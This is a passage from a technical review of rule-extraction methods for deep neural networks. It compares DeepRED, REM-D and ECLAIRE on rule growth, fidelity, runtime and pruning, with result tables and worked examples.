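Zilke ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks, varying the tree settings, the pruning of inputs and the share of the training data. Each run extracted rules for only one class and had a limit of 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours. Of the 141 runs, 65 (46 percent) exceeded one of these limits:

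| Network | Layer sizes | Training examples | Runs | Completed | Out of memory | Out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| artif-I (artificial) | 5-10-5-2 | 20,000 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II (artificial) | 5-10-5-2 | 3,348 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| letter (printed letters) | 16-40-30-26 | 1,239 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784-10-5-2 | 12,056 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
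| XOR | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 150 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

All 54 memory failures happened during merging, most during the first merge. Zilke believes that both rule sets were already so large that their combinations did not fit into memory. Most of the runs that exceeded the time limit did so while C4.5 was still building trees, and all of them had large training sets.

Depth alone cannot explain the failures. The XOR network has five hidden layers and caused none, while the other four networks have only two. The hand-built XOR network is unusually easy, though, because each of its neurons has very few connections. The networks for artif-I and artif-II have the same layer sizes, but artif-I failed nearly twice as often. Artif-I has six times as many training examples, and its classes depend on comparisons such as x3 > x4, which are hard for trees to approximate. Both differences lead to larger trees,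 and the experiment does not separate their effects.

In one MNIST run, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules even with small trees. The run used the most restrictive of the three tree settings and only 10 percent of the training data, about 1,200 examples, so it produced more than 200 rules per training example. Extraction finished, but the 24-hour limit ran out while the program was calculating the rules' fidelity. If the rules all excluded each other, each example could match at most one, so less than half a percent of the rules could match any training example at all. The true share may be higher, because rules that come from different upper rules can overlap.

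Using a better tree learner, C5.0, did not solve the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran REM-D and their version of DeepRED, both with C5.0, on two large physics datasets. In most settings, either extracting the rules or applying them took more than six hours. Even on an artificial XOR dataset of 1,000 examples, neither method finished within that time unless the minimum split size (μ), the number of examples a tree node needs before it can be split, was at least 25.

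*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) concludes that explaining a deep network's features end to end with decompositional methods "seems impractical", because describing a hidden feature in terms of the inputs takes a hierarchy of rules. But it finds that some layers have highly explainable rules, and suggests extracting rules only from those parts of a network.

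### Errors that accumulate

The merged rules contain the errors of all the trees they come from, so each extra layer can add more errors. Zilke quotes Sebastian Thrun's 1995 warning that approximate extraction methods can suffer from "cumulative errors".

Suppose that every tree is wrong on 2 percent of examples and that an example passes two tests in each tree. With one hidden layer, its predicted class depends on 3 trees, one for the class and one for each test. With two hidden layers it depends on 7 trees, and with three on 15. If the errors were independent, all of these trees would be right on 94 percent of examples with one hidden layer, 87 percent with two and 74 percent with three.

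In practice, the trees' errors are not independent. Several trees may be wrong on the same examples, such as those close to the network's decision boundary, which reduces the number of examples affected. Some errors also make no difference because another term already makes the premise false. However the errors overlap, 15 trees that are each wrong on 2 percent of examples can affect at most 30 percent of them.

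Pruning can make this worse. González and colleagues added a pruning step to DeepRED partly to limit the spread of errors, but they warn against generalising the intermediate rules too strongly, because the effect on the final rules can't be seen until the end. In their preliminary experiments, CRED's simplification step, which works well for one hidden layer, was too aggressive for deep networks.

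Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected ECLAIRE to outperform REM-D and DeepRED because it does not chain approximations through every layer. Their results fit this, but they compared whole methods with different tree settings. Neither they nor Zilke varied the number of hidden layers while keeping the task the same, so it is hard to say how much each extra layer reduces fidelity.

### Why rule counts vary so much

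The number of rules can change enormously when the same procedure runs on slightly different data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts and repeated every experiment five times, each time holding back a different part for testing. These repeats are called folds. The table gives the mean number of rules and the standard deviation across the five folds:

| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED with C5.0 | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
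| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR (artificial) | 3 | 9,150 ± 16,010 | 3,337 ± 6,281 | 87 ± 16 |
| MB-ER (breast cancer) | 2 | 4,141 ± 8,023 | 1,573 ± 2,936 | 48 ± 15 |
| MB-HIST (breast cancer) | 2 | 599 ± 355 | 71 ± 50 | 30 ± 12 |
| MAGIC (physics) | 3 | 5,143 ± 9,799 | 3,617 ± 6,748 | 396 ± 75 |
| MiniBooNE (physics) | 5 | 263 ± 298 | 1,183 ± 1,417 | 1,485 ± 132 |
| Letters | 2 | 16,203 ± 11,208 | 13,144 ± 10,369 | 1,219 ± 71 |

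On XOR, REM-D's rule count has a mean of 3,337 over five folds and a standard deviation of almost twice that. Five positive numbers can vary this much only if one of them is far larger than the rest. A single fold must have produced more than 12,000 rules, while the other four averaged fewer than 1,000. The mean is therefore a poor guide to how many rules a user would get from one run.

The table also understates the growth, because it includes only settings that finished within six hours. To finish in time on MiniBooNE, which had the deepest network, REM-D and DeepRED needed minimum split sizes of 2.5 and 3 percent of the training examples, large enough to keep their trees very small.

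Shams and colleagues had already noticed the variation in REM-D and, according to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, suspected that the network's random initial weights caused it. Training from different starting points could produce hidden layers that are easier or harder to describe with rules.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame the multiplication instead. Decision trees are very sensitive to their training data, so the same term can have a different number of replacement rules in each fold, and term-wise substitution multiplies these differences. Take a premise with ten terms. If each has two replacement rules in one fold and three in another, merging gives 1,024 rules in one case and 59,049 in the other. If the numbers were added instead of multiplied, the totals would be 20 and 30. ECLAIRE, which replaces a whole premise at once, avoids this product, and its standard deviation was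 between 6 and 41 percent of the mean, compared with 59 to 194 percent for the other two methods. (Shams is also an author of the ECLAIRE paper, so this is partly a change of mind.)

The multiplication explanation seems stronger insofar as it explains why small differences become huge, but it doesn't rule out that some of those differences come from the initial weights. A new initialisation changes the activations, which changes the trees, and REM-D would multiply these changes just as it multiplies changes due to the data. ECLAIRE's steadier counts show only that differences between networks need not lead to wildly different rule sets. To separate the two causes, one could extract rules from a single trained network using different samples of the data, and from several networks that differ only in their initial weights.

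The quality of the rules can vary even when their number stays steady. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which introduces a competing extraction method, tested ECLAIRE on networks with one hidden layer. For one network design, ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5 percent accurate in one fold and about 65 percent accurate in another.

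## How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication of rules

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented ECLAIRE (Efficient CLAuse-wIse Rule Extraction) at a 2021 NeurIPS workshop on explainable AI for debugging. Unlike DeepRED and REM-D, it replaces a whole premise at once instead of term by term, and it goes straight from each hidden layer to the inputs.

### The algorithm

ECLAIRE needs the trained network, the training inputs without their true classes, and a rule learner. Most of the experiments used C5.0, but any learner that produces IF-THEN rules would work. The procedure is:

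1. Run the training examples through the network and record all activations and predicted classes.
2. Pick a hidden layer and learn rules that predict the network's class from that layer's activations.
3. Take one of these rules. Label each training example TRUE if its activations satisfy the whole premise and FALSE if they do not.
4. Learn rules that predict these labels from the raw inputs.
5. Keep the rules that conclude TRUE, change their conclusion to the class of the rule from step 3, and add them to the final rule set.
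6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every rule of the layer, then go back to step 2 for the next hidden layer.

To classify a new example, ECLAIRE counts how many of the pooled rules for each class apply to it and picks the class with the most. If no rule applies, it assigns a default class.

ECLAIRE discards the rules whose conclusion is FALSE because they do not determine the class. An input that fails one premise for class 1 might satisfy another premise for class 1.

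Step 2 deals with all classes together, whereas DeepRED and REM-D go through their whole procedure once for each class.

Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXplain*, describe ECLAIRE's substitution as recursive, with each layer rewritten in terms of the one before until only inputs remain. This does not match the published pseudocode, in which step 4 always learns from the raw inputs. (Shams and Jamnik are authors of both papers.)

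### The earlier network again

The made-up network with two hidden layers and nine training examples, which predicts class 1 when x1 and x2 are far apart, is small enough to run ECLAIRE by hand. For layer h1, a tree that predicts the class from the activations gives three rules:

- IF h1,1 > 0.6 THEN class 1
- IF h1,1 ≤ 0.6 AND h1,2 > 0.6 THEN class 1
- IF h1,1 ≤ 0.6 AND h1,2 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 2

Only the example (0.9, 0.1) satisfies the first premise, and a tree over the inputs describes it as x1 > 0.7 AND x2 ≤ 0.3. Only (0.1, 0.9) satisfies the second premise, which has two terms. ECLAIRE fits a single tree to the whole premise and gets x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 > 0.7. DeepRED needed two trees and a merge for the same premise.

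The other seven examples satisfy the class 2 premise. Their tree has three leaves that predict TRUE, so layer h1 contributes five rules in total:

- IF x1 > 0.7 AND x2 ≤ 0.3 THEN class 1
- IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 > 0.7 THEN class 1
- IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 ≤ 0.7 THEN class 2
- IF x1 > 0.3 AND x2 > 0.3 THEN class 2
- IF x1 > 0.3 AND x1 ≤ 0.7 AND x2 ≤ 0.3 THEN class 2

Layer h2 has only two rules, IF h2,1 > 0.6 THEN class 1 and IF h2,1 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 2. Expressed over the inputs, the first premise gives two rules and the second gives three, the same five as before. The pseudocode collects rules in a set, which removes duplicates, so the final rule set has five rules instead of ten. The two rules for class 1 are the same ones DeepRED extracted.

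### Adding instead of multiplying

Suppose a layer has two rules for class 1, with t1 to t4 standing for tests on its neurons:

- IF t1 AND t2 THEN class 1
- IF t1 AND t3 AND t4 THEN class 1

If each term has four replacement rules, term-wise substitution turns the first rule into 4·4 = 16 rules and the second into 4·4·4 = 64, or 80 in total. ECLAIRE instead fits one tree to each premise and produces one rule for each leaf that predicts TRUE. Two trees with four such leaves each would give eight rules.

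Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues illustrate the difference with two diagrams, one ending in N1 + N2 rules and the other in N1·N2. However, N1 and N2 count the replacement rules for two whole premises in the first diagram and for two terms of the same premise in the second. For a single premise with two terms, the comparison is between N1·N2 rules and the number of rules one tree produces.

ECLAIRE's total number of rules is the sum of the counts for each layer, because it never substitutes into a rule that already came from a substitution. In the worst case for term-wise merging, four hidden layers led to over a billion rules, with two terms per premise and two replacement rules per term. If ECLAIRE found one class rule in each of four layers and replaced each rule's premise with four rules, the total would be 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16.

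Going straight to the inputs matters as much as replacing whole premises. A method that replaced whole premises but moved back one layer at a time could still turn each rule into four at every layer, so one rule could become 256 after four layers.

Four rules per premise is optimistic for a late layer, whose activations can depend on the inputs in complicated ways. A single tree could in principle need as many leaves as there are combinations of replacement rules, but the number of training examples limits how many rules a layer can contribute. A leaf predicts TRUE only if at least half of its training examples satisfy the premise, so it must contain at least one that does. If the layer's own rules come straight from a tree, each example satisfies exactly one of their premises. A layer can therefore contribute at most one rule per training example, and d hidden layers can contribute at most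 d·N rules for N examples. Pruned C5.0 rules can overlap, so they could exceed this limit, but the actual numbers are much lower. On the artificial XOR dataset, with 800 training examples per fold and three hidden layers, the limit would be 2,400 rules, and ECLAIRE averaged 87.

This also means that ECLAIRE does not produce the rules that match no training example, which make up most of a large product. That is usually an advantage, but some of those rules can be correct. Of the 128 rules that DeepRED found for Zilke's hand-built XOR network, 55 were correct but matched no training example. ECLAIRE never recombines what it learns about separate parts of a network, so with unpruned trees it could find at most the other 73.

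### Running time

The runtime theorem for ECLAIRE uses these symbols:

- d is the number of hidden layers.
- N is the number of training examples.
- m is the size of the largest layer, including the inputs.
- p_n and p_m describe the rule learner, whose running time on N examples with m features is O(N^p_n · m^p_m).

The notation O(…) gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors. If the learner gets its rules from a tree grown from the top down, ECLAIRE's running time is

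O(d · N^max(3, p_n+1) · m^p_m)

Because a tree fitted to N examples has at most N leaves, each layer has at most N rules, with at most N − 1 terms each. For one layer, ECLAIRE has to:

1. Run the rule learner once on the activations, which takes N^p_n · m^p_m steps.
2. Check each of up to N premises against N examples. With up to N − 1 terms per premise, this takes about N³ steps.
3. Run the rule learner once for each premise, which takes up to N · N^p_n · m^p_m = N^(p_n+1) · m^p_m steps.
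4. Copy the resulting rules into the final set. Each premise can have up to N replacement rules with up to N − 1 terms each, so this again takes about N³ steps.

The largest power of N is either 3 or p_n + 1, which explains the maximum in the theorem. Multiplying by the number of layers gives the factor d.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give C5.0's running time as O(N²·m), so p_n = 2 and p_m = 1. The exponent of N is max(3, 2 + 1) = 3, so ECLAIRE's running time is O(d·N³·m). Doubling the number of layers or their width doubles this bound, and doubling the number of training examples multiplies it by eight. In the bounds for DeepRED and REM-D, by contrast, the network's depth and the number of examples appear in the exponent.

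The bound assumes trees with one example in every leaf, so it is much too pessimistic for ordinary data. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues halved the training set on a large physics dataset, extraction took about half as long, rather than the eighth that the bound would suggest.

ECLAIRE still takes far more computation than the pedagogical baseline, which fits one tree. ECLAIRE fits one tree for each hidden layer and another for each rule found there, so five hidden layers with 30 rules each would require 155 trees. Hemker and colleagues point out that the running time of such methods increases linearly with the number of layers, which makes a pedagogical method attractive for very deep networks.

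ECLAIRE can finish sooner by processing several layers at once. Processing a layer requires only its activations, the predicted classes and the raw inputs, all of which are available after one run of the network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues spread the work over up to six threads on a laptop. DeepRED and REM-D have to process the layers in order, because the trees for one layer determine which terms the trees for the preceding layer must predict.

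### What relabelling the examples can add

Step 4 learns from the same inputs as the pedagogical baseline, so any improvement has to come from the labels. ECLAIRE gives these inputs new labels, which can be easier to learn. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the use of hidden layers an implicit form of data augmentation, although ECLAIRE adds no new inputs.

In their XOR dataset, each example has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. If a tree learner first splits on x1 > 0.5, both classes are equally common on each side, so the information gain is 0 bits. The same is true of x2 > 0.5, so information gain doesn't distinguish the two useful inputs from the eight irrelevant ones at the first split.

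Now suppose that the rules for some hidden layer split the class into two premises, one for examples with high x1 and low x2 and one for examples with low x1 and high x2. Each premise is true for a quarter of the examples, so the entropy of its labels is 0.81 bits. For the first premise, the test x1 > 0.5 produces one branch with only FALSE labels and another with half TRUE and half FALSE. This lowers the average entropy to 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.31 bits, so the learner has a useful first test.

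A layer that does not split the class in this way adds little. In the nine-example network, the premise h2,1 > 0.6 is true for exactly the examples that the network assigns to class 1. The tree for this premise therefore has the same inputs and labels as the baseline's tree, and the two trees are identical. This probably happens often in the last hidden layer of a two-class network, because a well-trained network tends to separate the classes there.

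When a class is split into many premises, each premise is true for only a few examples. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that this hurt ECLAIRE on their letter-recognition data. With 26 classes of similar size, each class has about 4 percent of the examples. If a layer needs five rules for one letter, an average premise is true for less than 1 percent of the examples, and C5.0 may predict FALSE for every example, in which case the class loses that rule. Giving more weight to the rarer label helped slightly. Replacing whole premises makes the problem worse, since a conjunction can never be true more often than any of its terms.

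### An ensemble of views

ECLAIRE treats the layers as separate descriptions of the same examples. Shuffling the order of the hidden layers in the recorded data would not change the final rule set. The rules therefore cannot show how one layer computes its activations from the previous layer.

For the nine-example network, DeepRED's intermediate rules include IF h1,1 > 0.6 THEN h2,1 > 0.6, which describes a step in the computation. ECLAIRE never learns rules like this. It learns which activations in each layer go with which class, but it outputs only rules from inputs to classes. *xDNN(ASP)* names this as the key difference from its own method, whose rules connect each layer to the one before.

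Leaving out these connections limits how far errors can spread. Each of ECLAIRE's final rules depends on only two trees, however deep the network is. The first predicts the class from a layer's activations, and the second predicts from the network's inputs whether the premise of a rule from the first tree holds. But the second tree has to learn in one step a mapping that DeepRED would split into several, and for a late layer this mapping can be hard to learn.

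Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare ECLAIRE to a random forest, which fits many decision trees to random samples of the examples and random subsets of the features, then combines their predictions by vote. A single tree is sensitive to its training data, but voting cancels out many of the differences between trees. ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers in place of the random samples. Each layer gives a different representation of the training set, and the researchers expect the combined rules to overfit less than a single tree. They describe the result as an ensemble of classifiers merged into one rule set.

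But a random forest often has hundreds of trees, while the networks in the ECLAIRE experiments had between two and five hidden layers. The layers are also not independent, since each is computed from the one before. The vote helps only if the rules from different layers make different mistakes. In the nine-example network, both layers gave the same five rules, so pooling them changed nothing. With two hidden layers, the vote can also end in a tie.

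Some evidence on the number of layers comes from video games. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, trained networks to play two Atari games from the positions of the objects on the screen and relations between them. They then used ECLAIRE to turn each network into rules that vote on the next move. The table gives the average reward over five episodes when the program received the exact positions:

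| Game | Inputs | Hidden layers | Network | ECLAIRE's rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | full set | 2 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Pong | full set | 1 | 17.0 | −15.8 |
| Pong | reduced set | 2 | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| Pong | reduced set | 1 | 14.6 | 10.6 |
| Boxing | full set | 2 | 93.0 | 91.2 |
| Boxing | full set | 1 | 97.0 | 77.4 |
| Boxing | reduced set | 2 | 78.8 | 67.2 |
| Boxing | reduced set | 1 | 47.4 | 46.0 |

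With the full set of inputs, the rules lost much less reward when the network had two hidden layers, as we would expect if a second layer improves the vote. With the reduced set, however, the rules from both Pong networks lost 4 points, and in Boxing the rules from the two-layer network lost more. Grandien and colleagues say that the trends are not entirely clear. The comparison also involves different networks, and a network with two layers may have learned a strategy that is easier to describe. A cleaner test would extract rules from the same network twice, first using both layers and then only one.

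### ECLAIRE*

A variant called ECLAIRE* treats the inputs as one more representation, alongside the hidden layers. Step 2 then also learns rules that predict the network's class from the raw inputs, as the pedagogical baseline does. These rules already test only inputs, so they need no substitution. In effect, ECLAIRE* adds the baseline's rules to the vote.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call ECLAIRE* an eclectic version of the method because it combines the decompositional and pedagogical approaches. They tested it on the letter-recognition data, where ordinary ECLAIRE had lower fidelity than the baseline, and ECLAIRE* did better than both. The hidden layers must therefore have contributed something the baseline's rules lacked, even though the rules from those layers were worse on average. They leave open whether the variant would also help on other datasets.

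## Pruning inputs, trees and intermediate rules

Deleting contradictory rules and redundant terms does not change what a rule set predicts, but it often leaves far too many rules. Stronger pruning produces a smaller rule set but changes its predictions, which loses some fidelity to the network. It can simplify the network before extraction, stop the trees from growing, or remove intermediate rules before they multiply.

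### Removing inputs with RxREN

RxREN (rule extraction by reverse engineering the neural network) is a pedagogical method that Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar published in 2012. It begins by discarding inputs that the network hardly uses, and Zilke borrowed this step for DeepRED:

1. Set one input to zero in every example and count how many of the network's predictions change. Repeat this for each input.
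2. Remove the input with the lowest count by setting all its weights to zero. If several inputs tie for the lowest count, remove them together.
3. Measure the network's accuracy. If it has fallen by more than a set limit, undo the last removal and stop. Otherwise, continue with the next-lowest count.

Zilke first tried this on a network for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. There was no retraining after the removals:

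| Pruning steps | Inputs left | Training error | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 784 | 0.89% | 4.67% |
| 1 | 657 | 0.88% | 4.63% |
| 2 | 580 | 1.32% | 4.95% |
| 3 | 465 | 4.37% | 6.84% |
| 4 | 355 | 11.62% | 12.45% |

The first two steps removed 204 pixels, about a quarter of the total, and raised the test error by less than 0.3 points, although the first step lowered it slightly. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so setting them to zero changes very little. The error grew much faster in later steps, partly because the method tests inputs one at a time. If two neighbouring pixels carry the same information, the network needs only one of them, so both get a low count, but removing both loses the information.

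In the main experiments, Zilke ran DeepRED without pruning and with pruning limited to an accuracy loss of 5 or 10 percent. Wherever DeepRED finished both without pruning and with the 5 percent limit, pruning reduced the number of terms. Raising the limit to 10 percent usually reduced it further, but a few rule sets for the letter network grew by up to three terms.

Zilke compared 13 groups of runs, where the runs in each group differed only in the pruning limit. In eight groups, DeepRED finished only with pruning. All four completed MNIST runs used pruning, one with the 5 percent limit and three with the 10 percent limit. Pruning was impossible for the XOR network because every input affects every prediction.

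The effect on fidelity varied. On artif-I, the 10 percent limit gave both the shortest rules and the highest fidelity. The letter network showed no clear trend. On MNIST, the 10 percent limit made fidelity much worse. DeepRED's MNIST results ranged from 120,426 terms with 94 percent fidelity to a single one-term rule with 87 percent. Zilke does not say which limits produced these two results, but the larger set probably came from the 5 percent run.

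If pruning lowers the network's accuracy, some loss of fidelity to the original is unavoidable. When accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, the pruned network must disagree with the original on at least 10 percent of the examples, so even rules that copied the pruned network perfectly would agree with the original on at most 90 percent.

Pruning can also remove inputs that the rules should include. In one of DeepRED's best rule sets for artif-I, pruning removed both x4 and x5, although the classes depend partly on whether x3 > x4 and x4 > x5. The rules are short partly because they omit these comparisons.

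### FERNN's connection pruning

FERNN prunes both neurons and connections, but only the connection pruning would have added anything to DeepRED. For each relevant hidden neuron, FERNN removes incoming connections with small weights. In Zilke's tests on sufficiently large datasets, this step removed no connections for most hidden neurons, so Zilke left it out. A likely reason is that, with many examples, some activations nearly always fall close to a threshold, where even a small weight can make a difference.

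Zilke had also tried to extend FERNN's neuron pruning to deep networks in a simpler way, by giving C4.5 the activations of all hidden layers at once. Zilke expected the tree to split mainly on neurons in the last hidden layer, because that layer feeds the output directly. A first test on a network with two hidden layers confirmed this, so the tree would be a poor guide to which neurons matter in the earlier layers.

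### Retraining the network

One can retrain a network to make its hidden neurons easier to describe, instead of pruning the finished network. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) does this for networks with one hidden layer. The method prunes connections, and if a hidden neuron still has many inputs, it trains and prunes a small network to reproduce that neuron's activation values. It repeats this until every hidden neuron has only a few inputs.

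González and colleagues took up the idea because DeepRED's success on Zilke's hand-built, sparsely connected XOR network was hard to repeat. When they trained fully connected networks with the same layer sizes on the same problem, DeepRED's rules were never more than 50 percent accurate on unseen examples. The rules for the first hidden layer depended on most of the inputs and overfitted the training examples.

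Their main remedy, weight sparseness pruning, removes connections evenly throughout the network:

1. For each remaining connection, count how many connections have already gone from the two neurons it joins, on the same side as the connection itself. Pick the one with the lowest count.
2. Set its weight to zero and retrain the network in blocks of 1,000 passes through the data.
3. If the accuracy returns to within 1 percent of the original, leave the connection out. If retraining stops helping before then, restore the connection and do not try it again.
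4. Return to step 1 until no untried connections remain.

The other remedy, activation polarisation, pushes activations towards −1 and 1, the ends of the hyperbolic tangent's range. Retraining adds a penalty for each hidden neuron:

penalty = ρ·log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ)·log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r))

Here r is the neuron's average absolute activation over all examples, and ρ is the target, which González and colleagues set to 0.99. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.31 for r = 0.7, 0.07 for r = 0.9 and zero for r = 0.99. The procedure increases the penalty's weight in small steps and stops when the network's accuracy falls or the activations are close enough to the target.

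González and colleagues tested both remedies on 20 Boolean functions with six to fourteen on/off inputs, one of which was the eight-input XOR problem. Each network had three hidden layers and learned its function perfectly from all possible inputs. González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, lists how retraining changed each network. Averaged over the 20 functions, the figures are:

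| Network | Connections removed | Average distance of activations from 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 0.71 |
| Pruned | 91% | 0.47 |
| Polarised, then pruned | 57% | 0.88 |

Pruning alone removed more connections than polarising the network first and then pruning, but it moved the activations towards the middle of their range. González and colleagues think this is because each remaining neuron has to distinguish more cases and uses intermediate values to do so. Describing these values takes several thresholds per neuron, which polarising first avoids.

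Both kinds of retraining made the intermediate rules much simpler. One of the functions is true if x1, x3 and x5 are all on, or if x2 is on and x0, x3, x4 and x5 are all off. DeepRED recovered it from both the original network and the polarised and pruned one. The rules from the inputs to the first hidden layer contained 35 terms for the original network but only eight for the retrained one, in which each neuron had an obvious role. For example, one test was true when x1 and x3 were both on, and another when x5 was on.

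With all the data available, retraining made little difference to the accuracy of the final rules, which was nearly always at least 95 percent. It mattered more when DeepRED had only part of the data. With a quarter of the examples, the rules from pruned networks were more accurate than a C4.5 tree fitted directly to the inputs on 16 of the 20 functions. Rules from networks that were polarised and then pruned were more accurate on 14 of 19. Both differences were statistically significant. Without retraining, DeepRED did not differ significantly from C4.5, so the hidden layers of ordinarily trained networks gave it no clear advantage over the pedagogical baseline.

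The benefit disappeared with more data, since C4.5 also did well with 75 or 90 percent of the examples. Retraining did not solve the XOR problem that had motivated it. No variant did better than chance with only part of the data, and the best result with all 256 inputs was 90.2 percent, from a pruned network.

Polarisation also makes it possible to limit each neuron to a single threshold. The neuron can then be described simply as on or off, and C4.5 does not have to compare many possible thresholds. In networks that were both polarised and pruned, using zero as the only threshold caused no significant loss of accuracy, though for one of the 20 functions C4.5 found no useful split and produced no rules. In networks that were only pruned, accuracy fell sharply. González had hoped that fewer thresholds would also lead to smaller intermediate rule sets and better predictions on unseen examples,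 but neither happened.

Retraining only helps someone who is free to change the network. The rules describe the retrained network, which may give different answers from the original or reach the same answers in a different way. A hospital that wants to understand a network it already uses therefore cannot rely on rules from a simplified replacement.

### Stopping trees early

The next opportunity to prune comes while the trees are growing. Zilke combined DeepRED's two stopping settings, class dominance (the threshold for the most common label's share) and minimum data size, in three ways:

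| Setting | Class dominance | Minimum data size | Smallest node C4.5 may split with 12,056 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small trees | 92% | 2% | 242 |
| Medium trees | 95% | 1% | 121 |
| Large trees | 99% | 0% | no minimum |

González interpreted Zilke's results as showing that larger trees give more faithful rules, and so used 99 percent dominance with a minimum size of 1 percent. But larger trees also produce more rules, which multiply during merging.

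Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues controlled tree size with a single setting, the minimum split size μ, which serves the same purpose as Zilke's minimum data size. They also used C5.0's winnowing option to prune apparently useless inputs before growing each tree.

Like a low class dominance threshold, a high μ can leave terms that are rarely true without replacement rules. Suppose a term is true for 30 of 1,000 examples and μ is 100. C5.0 can split the full set, but it has to stop when it reaches a node with 90 examples. If that node contains the 30 true examples and 60 false ones, it becomes a leaf that predicts false.

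DeepRED and REM-D then lose every rule that contains the term, and this can happen again at each layer. In ECLAIRE, a premise without replacements costs only the rules for that premise, and the other hidden layers may still cover the same examples. ECLAIRE can also afford a much lower μ, because its rules do not multiply. These are the values that gave the best results in the experiments, in training examples:

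| Task | Training examples per fold | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED with C5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 800 | 2 | 33 | 30 |
| MB-ER | 1,584 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MAGIC | 15,216 | 50 | 700 | 700 |
| MiniBooNE | 104,052 | 83 | 2,601 | 3,122 |
| Letters | 16,000 | 8 | 4,800 | 4,800 |

On MiniBooNE, REM-D and DeepRED needed a μ more than 30 times as high as ECLAIRE's. Their rule sets were smaller as a result, but their fidelity was only 87.3 and 86.4 percent, compared with 94.6 percent for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call these rule sets over-pruned.

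The letter data are a more extreme case. Each of the 26 letters makes up about 600 of the 16,000 training examples, but REM-D and DeepRED could split only nodes with at least 4,800. The trees had little chance of isolating a single letter, and both methods had a fidelity of about 4 percent, no better than guessing. REM-D still averaged more than 13,000 rules, so a high μ does not guarantee a small rule set.

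The high values of μ probably don't explain all of ECLAIRE's advantage. On MB-ER, all three methods did best with μ = 5, and ECLAIRE still had a fidelity of 94.7 percent, compared with 92.3 percent for the other two.

### Pruning the intermediate rules

Rules can also be pruned after they are extracted from the trees. CRED does this by merging similar rules, keeping only the variables that both rules test and the more general threshold for each. For example, a ≤ 0.3 AND b > 4 AND c > 2 merges with a ≤ 0.2 AND b > 3 AND d > 2 to give a ≤ 0.3 AND b > 3.

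CRED accepts a merge if the new rule is more "interesting" than the old ones, according to this measure:

J = p(r) · p(C|r) · log2(p(C|r) / p(C))

Here p(r) is the share of examples that the rule covers, p(C|r) is the share of those that belong to the rule's class C, and p(C) is the share of all examples in that class. Suppose that half of all examples belong to C, and that two rules each cover 10 percent of the examples without any errors, so each has J = 0.1. If the merged rule covers 40 percent of the examples but is right for only 80 percent of those, its J is 0.22, and CRED would accept it. With one hidden layer, the added errors may be acceptable in exchange for shorter rules.

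For deep networks, González and colleagues replaced this with a more cautious step. Starting with the least precise rule, their program tries deleting the rule, removing one of its terms, or merging it with another rule. It makes the change that most improves accuracy, and leaves the rule unchanged if nothing helps. Accuracy here means agreement with the term or class the rules are supposed to predict. The program applies this step to the rules from each tree and again after each substitution.

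González compared 293 configurations with and without this step, using all the data. The step made the final rules more accurate in 123 cases and less accurate in 7, and it made the intermediate rules much simpler. With only part of the data, accuracy on unseen examples rose in 146 of 691 cases and fell in 52. The step did harm on only a few problems, including XOR.

González's program also simplifies the rules without changing their meaning. It deletes any rule that is a stricter version of another, and merges pairs such as `a > 2 AND c > 3` and `a > 2 AND c ≤ 5` into `a > 2`, since every value of c satisfies at least one of the two tests on c. Such pairs often appear during substitution, and DeepRED cannot find them because it checks one rule at a time.

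### Four ways to limit ECLAIRE's growth

On large datasets, even ECLAIRE produces many rules and can be slow. It took about 49 minutes on MiniBooNE, using a network with five hidden layers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used this task to test four ways to reduce the work.

Raising μ is the simplest. It can greatly reduce the number of rules, though sometimes at the cost of fidelity.

ECLAIRE can also use only some of the hidden layers. Using one layer in every three halved the running time and the number of rules, with very little loss of fidelity. This is stronger evidence about the value of additional layers than the Atari results, which compared different networks. In this network, at least, the layers seem to provide mostly the same information, and including all five in the vote improves fidelity very little.

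Using fewer training examples works about as well. Halving the data, which also roughly halves the running time, cut the number of rules by about half and lowered fidelity by at most 0.5 points. But half of MiniBooNE is still more than 50,000 examples, so the result may not hold for small datasets. Zilke found a similar pattern for DeepRED on the much smaller artif-II and letter datasets. Going from 10 to 25 percent of the training data improved fidelity, but using more than that often made no difference or lowered it. Zilke could not explain the decline. The XOR network was an exception, since DeepRED needed all 150 training examples to reproduce it perfectly.

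The last option is to drop the intermediate rules with the lowest confidence before replacing their premises. A rule's confidence is the share of the training examples satisfying its premise that the network assigns to the class the rule predicts. If 40 examples satisfy the premise and the network assigns 30 of them to that class, the confidence is 0.75. Dropping the lowest 25 percent had very little effect on fidelity, and it saves time because ECLAIRE fits a new tree for every rule it keeps.

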